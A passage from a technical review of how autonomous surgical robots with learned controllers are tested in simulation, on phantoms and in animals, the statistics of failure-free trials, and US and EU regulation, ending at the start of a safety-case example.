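|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice with missing images | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No practice in recovering from errors | 80% | 78% | 34% |
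| Half the grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No measured angle of the retractor | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| No masking | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| No smoothing of the movement | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |

The version without masking ranked third of eight in simulation but last on the robot, and the version without recovery practice did the reverse. Across the eight versions, the correlation between grasp rates in simulation and on the robot is only about 0.29, and the ranking error is about 0.36.

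Without masking, the policy depended on the whole image. Unlike the simulated tests, the real drapes, lights and model abdomen did not resemble its training scenes. Masking removed most of that difference. The masked versions also had an advantage in simulation, because the program supplied a perfect outline of the retractor, whereas on the robot a segmentation network estimated it.

The simulator also contains no deformable tissue, so it can measure how far the retractor moves but not whether the wound stays open. A version of the system without the straight final approach had a median shift of the retractor's tip of 5.5 mm in simulation, slightly better than the full system's 6.7 mm. On the robot, it kept the exposure less than half as often as the full system.

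Wang and colleagues' results show that a simulator can be accurate for one version of a policy and misleading for another. If they had tested only the full system, the match between 94% and 90% would have looked like strong support for the simulator.

### Comparing forces and deformations

To check a simulator's physics, an engineer can grip or press real tissue and record the instrument's movement, the force and the tissue's changing shape. The engineer then repeats the movement in simulation and compares the results with the recordings. Any recordings used to adjust the simulator's settings should be left out of this comparison. The comparison should also include very simple predictions as a baseline, because an error in millimetres means little by itself.

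Oh and colleagues compared their simulated appendix with five lifts performed by a surgeon. The simulation's typical error in the position of points along the appendix was 11.8 mm, only slightly better than the 14.2 mm error from predicting that the appendix would not move at all. Moving every point by the same amount as the gripper, a rule with no tissue physics, did clearly better, with an error of 5.9 mm.

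Raising the simulated stiffness 32-fold, from 6 to 192 kilopascals, reduced the error only from 12.3 to 11.6 mm. The researchers suspect the main problem is how they fixed the appendix in place, since the camera could not see its natural attachments.

Oh and colleagues had no force measurements. In one comparison with video, they measured how sharply the lifted appendix sloped away from the gripper, and every stiffness from 3 to 48 kilopascals agreed with the video. For spring-like tissue, a simulator could therefore match the video and still be wrong about the force by a factor of 16. Testing a force cap in such a simulator would show very little about whether the robot will tear real tissue. Oh and colleagues propose the simulator for screening policies and do not claim that its tissue is biologically realistic.

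Sensors can supply the missing measurements. In *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026), researchers measured force with a sensor under a platform holding pig liver while a robot pulled on the tissue. Del Maestro (2026), in *Novel Ex-vivo Calf Brain Model with Integrated Sub-Skull Force Sensors*, describes a calf-brain platform with a typical force error below 0.005 newtons. Similar recordings could show whether a simulator's forces are realistic, at least for organs removed from the body. Living tissue bleeds and moves, so it would need its own measurements.

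### Checking rankings and failures

A ranking test should include policies with known faults, as Wang and colleagues' did, and enough real attempts to rank the policies reliably. In ten attempts, a policy that succeeds half the time has about a 90% chance of scoring from 30% to 70%. With only ten attempts per policy, the real ranking may therefore be wrong, and a perfect simulator would then appear to make mistakes.

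A simulator can also match the robot's success rate without reproducing any of its failures. For example, if the robot drops the needle in attempts 1 and 2 of ten, and the simulated robot drops it in attempts 8 and 9, both success rates are 80%. A better test starts the simulation shortly before each real failure and replays the same commands. The developer can then report how many failures recur, whether they happen in the same way, and how many successful attempts wrongly fail when replayed.

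Such a test can also check an explanation for a failure. Yu and colleagues trained a policy in ORBIT-Surgical to lift a needle, and it succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts on a real robot. They attribute the failures to cable stretch, which their simulator does not model. If they are right, adding realistic stretch to the simulator should make the simulated robot fail in many of the same attempts.

Large numbers of simulated runs cannot replace these comparisons. The chance of a real failure is at most the chance of a simulated failure plus the chance that the robot fails where the simulator shows success. For example, 3,000 simulated runs without a failure might put the chance of a simulated failure below 0.1%. If 50 matched real attempts also succeed, the chance that the robot fails where the simulator shows success could still be almost 6%, so the chance of a real failure could be about 6%.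 The 50 real attempts alone would have given nearly the same limit, so the simulated runs add little evidence that failures are rare. Simulation is much more useful for finding failures.

### When the simulator shares the controller's model

Suppose a safety filter keeps a knife away from the muscle under a tumour. It calculates the position of the tip from the motor readings, but the cables have stretched and the tip is really 1 mm closer to the muscle. If the estimated gap is ĥ and the real gap is h, then

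ĥ = h + 1 mm.

The filter correctly keeps ĥ above zero, but the knife can still go almost 1 mm into the muscle. If the simulator uses the filter's own formula to calculate where the tip is, ĥ and h are always equal in simulation, so the simulated knife never touches the muscle, even in a million runs.

Those runs would still help find programming errors, time steps that are too long and situations where the filter has no solution. They would not test whether the formula gives the right position. Kim and colleagues' simulated tumour cut has this weakness, since the simulation supplied the tumours' exact positions and left out cable hysteresis.

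A learned controller can share assumptions with its simulator in less obvious ways. The liver-pulling controller in *Learning-Based Adaptive Control* uses a network that estimates how tissue will deform. The simulated tests changed the tissue's outline and the area to expose but kept the deformation settings from the network's training data, so they did not test the controller on new materials. The researchers did that later with a sponge and pig liver.

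World models can be trained on the same data as the policies they test. Zbinden and colleagues trained both on recordings from the same suture-pad dataset. If a dataset contains no bleeding, the policy has not learned to handle blood, and the world model has not learned to show it. *Surgical WAM* (2026) uses one network to predict the video and choose the robot's commands. Its predictions can help it act, but they would be a poor independent test because the same mistake could affect both the command and the predicted result.

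A more demanding test simulates errors that the controller's model leaves out. For the knife, an engineer could add cable stretch, delayed images, a misplaced muscle boundary and tissue several times as stiff as expected, first separately and then together. The range of each error should come from measurements on the real robot and tissue. The engineer should report the combinations that break a limit, since an average across all runs could hide them.

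## Testing on phantoms, removed organs and animals

Developers usually test a surgical robot first on a phantom (an artificial model of the anatomy), then on organs removed from animals, then in living animals and finally in patients. Each new stage exposes the robot to problems that the earlier ones left out and allows fewer trials, so the evidence becomes more relevant but statistically weaker.

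### What each stage adds

Researchers can return a phantom to the same shape after every attempt, which makes it useful for finding frequent faults. However, plastic and silicone don't tear, burn or separate into layers as tissue does. Removed organs do all three, and no two are alike, but they don't reproduce bleeding or breathing. Tests on living animals include both, along with swelling and wound healing.

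Laboratory animals are usually young and healthy, but patients may have tumours, inflamed tissue or scars from earlier operations, and some take blood thinners. A robot may not encounter these conditions until its first clinical trials.

### Steering a colonoscope

*In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* (Kume, Taira and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks trained on 12 insertions that one expert made in a colon phantom. One network finds the open channel or a fold in the image to determine where the tip should point. The other controls whether the colonoscope advances or withdraws and how fast the tip bends. The robot reached the end of the colon by itself in 62 of 72 trials (86%), and an operator had to take over once in each of the other ten. The phantom was in its simplest configuration, without the large loops that make colonoscopy difficult.

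The 72 trials exclude 15 others in which lubricant covered the lens and the networks could not interpret the image. If these count as failures, the success rate drops to 62 of 87, or 71%. Dirty lenses are common in real colonoscopy, so a safety estimate should include them. Kume and colleagues plan to automate lens washing, then test on harder phantoms, removed pig colons, live animals and selected low-risk patients.

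Other robots use a magnet outside the body to pull the tip of the endoscope along. One of these, the Magnetic Flexible Endoscope, has so far navigated only in live pigs, according to Kume and colleagues. In *Autonomous navigation of a magnetic colonoscope*, Huang, Yen and colleagues (2021) put force sensors between the robot arm and its magnets. The force measurements helped the robot track the endoscope and let the researchers monitor safety during navigation.

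### Sewing bowel in four pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches together two cut ends of bowel. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) describes its first keyhole operations in living animals. Most of STAR is not learned. A program plans a row of stitches between fluorescent markers on the bowel, and the operator selects or approves a plan. A neural network detects the pause between breaths, when the robot can safely place a stitch.

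The first tests used a phantom bowel, which the researchers moved back and forth to imitate breathing, although they call these tests "ex vivo". STAR placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. In four live pigs it placed 66% of 86 stitches correctly, and the operator had to adjust the other 29. The adjustments averaged 3.9 mm and reached 8.2 mm, although the planned distance between stitches was only 3 mm. Swollen tissue did not always fit into the tool's jaws, gas leaked from the abdomen, and the tool bent against its entry port.

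Living bowel is also harder for surgeons. In the single comparison operation, a surgeon working by hand got 57% of 21 stitches right the first time. But the pigs had extra protection during the robotic operations, because the operator had to approve every firing of the needle.

A week later, the researchers removed the joined bowel and raised the pressure inside it until it leaked, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi). The average leak pressure was 0.69 psi, with a standard deviation of 0.59. With four animals and no reading above 1.2 psi, these figures imply that at least one join leaked below about 0.2 psi. Saeidi and colleagues consider the average consistent with their earlier open operations, but each patient's risk of a leak depends on the strength of their own join.

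### Eight removed gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two learned policies for the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal. The upper policy chooses an instruction in ordinary language, such as moving the left gripper closer, and the lower policy turns it into motion. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the researchers also deliberately put the robot into bad positions and recorded how to recover. They collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders.

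The robot then completed the work without human help on all eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It still made mistakes. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the upper policy redirects it to a single tube. The 100% success rate counts such recoveries as successes, so it doesn't measure how often the robot came close to a harmful action.

The team also tested disturbances by changing the robot's starting position and adding blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. Dye changes the colours in the image, but it doesn't keep flowing from a cut vessel as blood would.

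### Learned controllers in living animals

In 2025, Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) took policies trained by reinforcement learning in the SurRoL simulator and ran them on a surgical robot in a live animal, without retraining them. The robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels. The university's announcement, CUHK (2025), describes stable performance under different lighting and tissue appearances, but doesn't give the number of trials, success rates or injury counts. It is evidence that the robot can do these tasks, but it can't be used to estimate how often they go wrong.

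In a September 2026 experiment, Yee, Oh and colleagues went further by letting a learned policy cut with electrical energy (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They then trained a diffusion policy on these recordings and ran it once in each of four other rabbits.

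The policy removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one robot arm with its joints in an awkward configuration, a software limit stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation, with no visible abnormality.

In the three successes, the surgeon still had to indicate each stage of the operation with a key, because the network meant to recognise the stage matched the surgeon's judgement in only 24.6% of control steps. The policy was in control for just 66 seconds in total. It applied the electric current for 10.8 of those seconds, and the cutting jaws were closed at every recorded moment while it did so.

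The robot's shafts had to pivot at the entry points in the abdominal wall. The largest deviation from these points was 0.23 mm in a rabbit cadaver. In the live rabbits it was 0.84 mm, well below the 5 mm at which the software would stop the robot. The only deviations above 5 mm that day occurred while a person was steering the arms.

The patent firm Mewburn Ellis says in *No Hands on Deck* that the Toumai robot removed a live pig's gallbladder without human intervention and completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt. A percentage of steps from one pig gives little information about injuries or about how the robot would perform on another animal.

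In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera during longer operations, in which surgeons removed a kidney from each of two pigs. It worked without intervention for 90.8% of the time in one operation and 76.6% in the other. In the second, the pig's bowel swelled and the network misclassified it as connective tissue. The camera then moved the wrong way and occasionally touched the bowel, which smeared the lens. The researchers saw no injury from the camera, but they report survival only during the operation, and a bruise or small tear in the bowel might not cause symptoms until later.

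### First patients

Some robots already treat patients autonomously, but under easier conditions than those in soft-tissue surgery. Saeidi and colleagues cite CyberKnife, which treats brain and spine tumours with radiation under human supervision. It does not touch the tumour, and the surrounding bone is rigid. Newer systems use learned vision to guide the instruments. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes one from Horizon Surgical, an eye robot whose software identifies the tissues and guides the arms. A surgeon operated with the robot in its first trial in people, so the trial is not evidence that a learned controller can work alone.

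### Limits in force during the tests

| Test | Limits and checks | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscope in a phantom | Push of at most 20 newtons; bending torque of at most 0.5 newton-metres | How the force spreads along the bowel wall |
| STAR in pigs | Pivot at the entry port; low speed limits; warning of predicted collisions | Force at the tip of the tool |
| SRT-H on removed gallbladders | None mentioned in the abstract or on the project page | |
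| Long and colleagues in a live animal | None described in CUHK's announcement | |
| Appendix removal in rabbits | Stop at 5 mm of deviation at the entry point; joint limits; five checks before the current turns on | Whether the right tissue is between the jaws |
| Camera control in pigs | Pivot at the entry port | Contact between the camera and tissue |

These are thresholds and geometric rules, which can prevent harm but don't prove that the robot stays in a safe set. Barrier functions can supply such a proof, but their tests so far have been more modest, such as Piccinelli and colleagues' test of a surgeon-steered instrument in a removed pig's eye and SSP's few trials with a needle and gauze.

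In the rabbit experiment, the current turns on only if five simple checks pass: the policy's signal is strong enough, the policy has output the command twice in a row, the jaws are closed, the system is armed and the operator's safety switch allows it. These checks would still allow current if the jaws had closed on the wrong tissue.

### What a run without failures proves

For n independent trials without a failure, the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate p that is plausible at 95% confidence. When n is large, its solution is close to

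p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is where the figure of 3,000 trials for a rate below 1 in 1,000 comes from. Small numbers of trials need the exact solution, which is 63% after three trials, the number of rabbits in which Yee and colleagues' policy got to act.

If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, so it takes about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The robot also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For an 80% chance, the true rate has to be about 1 in 13,000.

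Animal trials can reveal common problems, but they can't show that a rare injury is rare enough, because no laboratory will operate on 3,000 pigs to test one version of a policy.

Counting smaller steps doesn't get around this. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders, or 136 tasks in all. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, the failure rate per task could be up to 2.2%. But a patient needs all 17 tasks to succeed, and the chance of at least one failure is then

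1 − 0.978¹⁷ = 31%,

the same limit as for eight whole gallbladders.

### Repeated attempts on one organ

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Attempts on the same organ often aren't, because a sharp bend that makes one attempt fail will probably make the next one fail too. In *EndoRSI* (2026), researchers steered an endoscopic robot through windpipes from pigs. They ran each policy seven times in each of three windpipes, then did a second round with three more. They treated the windpipes as the independent units and the seven attempts in each as repetitions.

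The choice of unit matters a great deal. Imagine that a policy has no failures in 21 attempts on three windpipes. If all the attempts were independent, its failure rate could be up to 13%. If every attempt in a windpipe had to end the same way, there would really be only three trials, and the limit would be 63%. Statisticians often handle cases in between with an effective number of trials,

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

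where m is the number of attempts per organ and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, the 21 attempts count as about five, and the limit is roughly 43%. A series without failures gives no way to estimate ρ, so a cautious developer counts organs or animals.

Trials run on the same day can also share the robot's calibration. Yee and colleagues operated on all four rabbits in one day, and if the robot happened to be well calibrated then, it might have done worse a month later. The count of trials starts over after retraining, because trials of the old policy don't measure the new policy's failure rate.

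### Patients unlike the test cases

Even independent trials describe only the kind of case in the test. Imagine a robot that completes 60 operations without a failure after the researchers have excluded the 10% of animals with abnormal anatomy. Its failure rate in normal anatomy is at most about 4.9%. The trials put no limit at all on its failure rate in the excluded group. If it always failed there, the overall rate could be

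0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.4%.

More trials on normal anatomy would never bring this below 10%. Developers can instead deliberately include difficult cases, such as scarred tissue, poor views and unusual vessels, and report the results for each group separately. Animal tests can't cover every human disease, so some of these groups won't be tested until the first patients are treated. This is a reason to begin with low-risk patients and a surgeon ready to take over.

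### What to record besides completion

A robot can complete a task and still cause harm, or it can commit few violations only because it does nothing. Yee and colleagues saw the second problem when they compared policies in simulation. One policy broke the entry-point limit in only 6% of runs, but it never closed the jaws on tissue. They also found that copying the surgeon more closely did not make a policy safer. As they let more of the image network adapt to the demonstrations, the average copying error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but violations of the limit rose from 6% to 69% of runs. Developers therefore have to measure safety directly, alongside task completion.

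For each constraint violation, researchers should record how far the robot went past the limit and for how long. Where possible, they should measure this with a separate sensor, since the robot's own estimate may contain the error that caused the violation.

Tests need to report peak force as well as average force. Kume and colleagues' robot pushed the colonoscope with 8.2 newtons on average, compared with 5.5 for the expert. Both averages are far below the 20-newton cap, but a brief push at the cap could do more damage than minutes at 8 newtons. STAR could not measure the force on the tissue because its sensor sat outside the body and gave six readings, too few to separate the forces at the entry port from those at the tip, which together involved at least seven unknowns.

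Near misses are more frequent than injuries, so researchers can learn more from them in a small study. A useful measure is the smallest distance to each limit in every run. Ten runs that all stay 4 mm from a vessel are much more reassuring than ten that include one that comes within 0.1 mm, although neither series contains a violation. SRT-H's attempt to clip both tubes would also count as a near miss.

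The results should include every human intervention, with its cause and what the robot was about to do, as well as any interruptions and excluded trials. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a surgeon used a new console to control a robot during a pig's gallbladder removal. The robot's position feedback stalled for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart the software. The researchers excluded this period from their movement analysis, which is reasonable for judging smoothness, but in a safety study the stall would be one of the most important events.

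Heat from an electric knife can weaken the bowel wall, which may perforate days after the operation. Finding such delayed damage requires follow-up, blood tests and microscopic examination of the tissue. *Prospective single-arm study of gastric surgery in experimental animals* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded blood loss, laboratory changes and adverse events in eight pigs after surgeon-controlled robotic operations. Saeidi and colleagues examined the healed bowel under a microscope after a week and found no significant difference in inflammation from the hand-sewn bowel, but with only one hand-sewn animal, they could easily have missed a difference.

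## What regulators ask for and how a safety case would answer

A company that has tested a robot on animals still needs permission to try it on patients and, later, to sell it. The regulator judges the whole device for a stated use, so a proof about the safety filter can only be part of the evidence. Both American and European rules were developed around machines whose movements a surgeon commands or plans, and a robot that performs ESD cuts with a learned controller fits them poorly.

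### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. For most moderate-risk (Class II) devices, the manufacturer argues in a 510(k) submission that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request, and if it is granted, the device becomes a predicate for later ones. High-risk (Class III) devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must show safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison with another device.

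Surgical robots have mostly used the 510(k) route. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), Intuitive applied on 12 December 2025 to sell da Vinci instruments with force feedback, and the FDA found them substantially equivalent on 11 March 2026, 89 days later. The FDA cleared them under regulation 876.1500, which covers endoscopes and their accessories.

This comparison would be harder to make for an ESD robot that cuts by itself. Substantial equivalence requires the same intended use, and new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Autonomous cutting raises the question of whether the robot can recognise the muscle layer, which did not apply to a teleoperated knife. Agler warns that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs a PMA. The point at which autonomy would require a PMA is unsettled. The agenda for a July meeting,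 the Society for Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery* (2026), includes the question of when automation "changes the regulatory question" and when it only adds features.

The FDA's undated page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says that today's devices are not robots because they cannot operate without direct human control. It also says that the FDA cleared robotic devices for operations common in cancer patients, such as prostate removal, based on 30 days of follow-up. For ESD, 30 days would reveal most perforations and delayed bleeding, but not whether the tumour grows back.

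To collect data on patients before approval, the company would need an investigational device exemption, which is the FDA's permission for a trial of a device that carries significant risk. The company can also ask the FDA what evidence to collect, and Agler says a written answer usually takes 70 days. Agler says the evidence for autonomous functions could include bench, animal and clinical studies, validation of the algorithm, and human factors testing, which examines how people use and misuse the device.

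### The draft guidance of September 2026

In September 2026 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices: Premarket Submissions*, with non-binding recommendations on what manufacturers should include in their applications. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, describes a 50-page document with criteria for stability and latency, control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training, among other subjects.

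According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's summary, the FDA's draft covers teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous systems and systems whose console is outside the operating room, though the FDA adds that some of the recommendations may be relevant to both. A teleoperated arm with a no-go zone would presumably still count as teleoperated, but a robot that makes the ESD cut itself while an endoscopist supervises presumably would not.

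Several of the draft's topics also apply to a learned controller, but the quantities to measure are different. In teleoperation, latency is mainly the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, and a surgeon who notices it can slow down. In an autonomous robot, the important delay is between an image and the command that depends on it, which the safety filter can compensate for only if someone has measured it and included it in the margin. For position control, a surgeon can watch the screen and correct a tip that is 2 mm off, but a filter that calculates the tip's position from stretched cables has no such correction.

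The Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed), which represents device makers, urged the FDA on 23 November to make the guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, Targeted News Service reported. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers to questions about animal testing and how to evaluate simulations.

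One reason to let companies choose their own tests is that a test designed for a rigid four-armed robot may make little sense for a flexible endoscope. But without common tests, nobody can compare the results. Research on learned surgical controllers already has this problem.

The FDA plans to finish the guidance soon and lists it among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Neither document would be a set of requirements for autonomous surgery.

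### The workshop on autonomous robots

The FDA took up autonomy separately, at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to describe their experience, to help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the topics. The agency is still discussing terminology for these devices, so it is some way from setting a safety threshold they must meet.

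The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. That is considerable experience, but mostly with robots that follow a surgeon's hand movements.

Some recent FDA pages use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" because Executive Order 14434 directed federal agencies to make the change. On these pages, SI refers to the same software that AI did and does not indicate how capable that software is.

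The FDA is also consulting on medical devices that use generative AI. In *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, the law firm Katten stresses that the agency's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper could still matter for surgery, because diffusion policies use the same family of methods as image generators. It is unclear whether the FDA would treat a network that generates movements as generative AI.

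### Machines that already cut by themselves

Robots that cut without a surgeon steering them predate the da Vinci. Medmarc dates the first American use of a surgical robot to a 1992 hip replacement in Sacramento. The robot, ROBODOC, milled a cavity in the thigh bone for the implant. The surgeon planned the cavity on a CT scan, the team clamped the leg to the robot and aligned the scan with the bone, and the robot then cut along the plan. A sensor stopped the robot if the bone shifted. The FDA cleared ROBODOC in 2008.

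The AquaBeam system treats an enlarged prostate by removing tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water. During the operation, the surgeon draws the boundary of the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and the machine moves the jet along the gland and adjusts its depth to match the drawing. The surgeon watches on ultrasound and can stop the jet by releasing a foot pedal. The FDA granted the system's De Novo request in 2017, supported by a randomised trial that compared the treatment with standard surgery in 181 patients.

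These machines show that the FDA will accept automatic cutting if a surgeon sets the boundary and can interrupt the cut. They are much weaker evidence about a learned controller, because in both machines the surgeon approves the path or boundary before the tool moves, so an engineer can check the whole movement in advance. A learned ESD controller would choose each movement from the latest image, and nobody can list those images beforehand. The stomach wall also moves with every breath and changes as the knife cuts it, while a prostate stays roughly in place. AquaBeam has a different intended use, so it cannot serve as a predicate for ESD.

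A newer version, HYDROS, uses AI to help plan the treatment, but the surgeon confirms the plan before the jet starts. The FDA has also authorised AI for endoscopy. Agler's examples include GI Genius, authorised in 2021, which helps find possible signs of colon cancer in the video. If GI Genius marks a harmless fold, the endoscopist can look and dismiss the mark, but an ESD robot that mistakes muscle for submucosa will have cut the muscle by the time the endoscopist sees the error.

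An ESD developer could borrow the older design by having the endoscopist approve a cutting line and limiting the learned controller to small corrections around it. The robot would then be closer to AquaBeam than to a policy that chooses its own route. The main difficulty would remain, because the approved line lies on the surface and the muscle is underneath.

### Changing a trained model after approval

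SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, points out in a white paper that device classes were designed for products with fixed functions. A learned controller is easy to change, and its manufacturer may want to retrain it each month on new recordings. But under the ordinary rules for a 510(k) device, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission.

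Since a change in the law in 2022, a manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for AI, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. RAPS (2025) reports that AdvaMed wants the FDA to review this guidance to make it consistent with the guidance on managing AI devices.

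When a new endoscope camera comes out, a plan for the ESD robot might allow the company to retrain the network that estimates the muscle's position. The protocol would require the company to fix the test images in advance, keep them out of training, and reject the new network if its error ever exceeded the filter's margin. The company could not use a plan to extend the robot from the stomach to the colon, which has a much thinner wall, if that changed the robot's intended use.

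The error of a learned motion model can change with the policy, as it did in *SSP*, so keeping the same filter would not make every new policy acceptable. After each retraining, the protocol has to measure that error again with the new policy and the filter running together.

Some faults will appear only after the robot is on sale. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. At that volume, a fault that injures one patient in 100,000 would injure about 31 people a year, yet no trial of practical size would find it. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, but the agency cautions that the reports contain duplicates and errors, and that it is often impossible to tell from them whether the device was the cause. The cause would be easier to establish if the robot recorded its commands, images and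 filter corrections.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

The FDA accepts simulated results as part of an application if the manufacturer shows that the model is credible enough for its purpose. Under its 2023 guidance, the manufacturer states the question to be decided and the model's exact role in answering it, then rates the risk of relying on the model. This risk depends on how much the simulation contributes to the answer and how serious a wrong answer would be. A higher risk requires stronger evidence that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.

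Suppose a company uses a simulation to show that the knife stops in time when the cables stretch. If the company also tests the robot on 50 removed stomachs with worn cables, the simulation is supporting evidence. If the simulation is the only evidence, its influence is high and an error could lead to a perforation, so the company would need to show that it closely matches measured cable stretch and cutting forces. Oh and colleagues compared their simulated appendix only with video, so it would not qualify for a question about force.

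The guidance covers models that start from physics or other known mechanisms, such as finite-element models of tissue. It does not cover models that consist only of machine learning, including the video world models that researchers now use to rank surgical policies. A company may still submit results from these video models, but it would have to work out with the FDA how to show that the results are credible. This caution seems justified, given how much the models' accuracy varied from task to task.

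### European law

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. Manufacturers of most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Some older products can stay on sale under certificates from the previous law until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but a new ESD robot cannot.

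The robot might belong in Class III, the highest class. One classification rule puts an active therapeutic device in this class if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient, and lists closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that identifies tissue in an image and decides where to cut could meet this description, though a manufacturer might argue that locating an instrument or a tissue layer is not diagnosis.

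European law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which is stricter than requiring an acceptable level of risk. If a company could add a working safety filter, it could not leave it out merely because its robot already caused perforations as rarely as an average endoscopist.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs, and show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. People overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. This is hard to meet in surgery because no single way of halting is safe at every stage.

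The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed that these requirements apply to medical devices through device law rather than directly. The Act's counterpart to the American change plan is a rule that changes the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

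### The standards behind both systems

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic rely on international standards for much of the technical detail.

| Standard | Subject | Use for a learned ESD controller |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Managing the risks of any medical device | Links each hazard to a control measure and to evidence that the measure works |
| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining device software | Requires the most thorough process where a software failure could cause death or serious injury |
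| IEC 80601-2-77 | Basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment | Covers hazards of the robot itself, such as unintended motion |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy | Helps to describe which decisions the machine takes; a technical report with no binding requirements |

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. It leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptable level of risk but ranks the ways to reduce it, with safer design first, protective measures in the device second, and warnings and training last. As an example of safer design, endoscopists already use an ESD knife with a ceramic ball on its tip that makes it harder to push through the muscle. A safety filter is a protective measure. Training the endoscopist to watch for mistakes ranks last, so a company could hardly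 offer supervision as its main defence against perforation.

IEC 62304 fits the filter better than the policy. The filter is a short program, and an engineer can trace each line to a requirement. For the policy, which is a neural network, the engineer can document the data, training and tests, but no part of the code corresponds to "do not cut muscle". This is a practical reason to put the safety-critical limit in a separate program.

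IEC TR 60601-4-1 describes autonomy in terms of who monitors the situation, generates the options, selects one and carries it out. In the AquaBeam design, the surgeon selects the boundary and the machine carries out the cut. A learned controller that reroutes around a vessel also generates and selects options, even if its makers describe it as an assistant.

### A safety case for one automated cut

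A safety case brings this evidence together in a single argument. It starts with a claim about the device in a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives the evidence for each. The FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014 but does not require them for devices in general. Their main weakness is that the manufacturer writes them and can easily collect only favourable evidence, so a useful safety case also identifies the gaps in its evidence.

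Suppose the robot performs only one step of ESD, the cut through the mucosa around an early stomach tumour. An endoscopist marks the tumour, injects the fluid and approves the cutting line. A learned policy moves the knife, and a CBF filter limits how deep it goes. The safety case covers tumours up to 20 mm across in patients without scarring. The numbers in this example are invented unless they come from a named study.

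The top claim is that the robot's cut perforates the stomach in fewer than 1 in 100 operations on these patients. Bleeding and cuts into the tumour would each need a similar argument.

| Sub-claim | Evidence the company could offer | Main gap | Contribution of a CBF proof |
|---|---|---|---|
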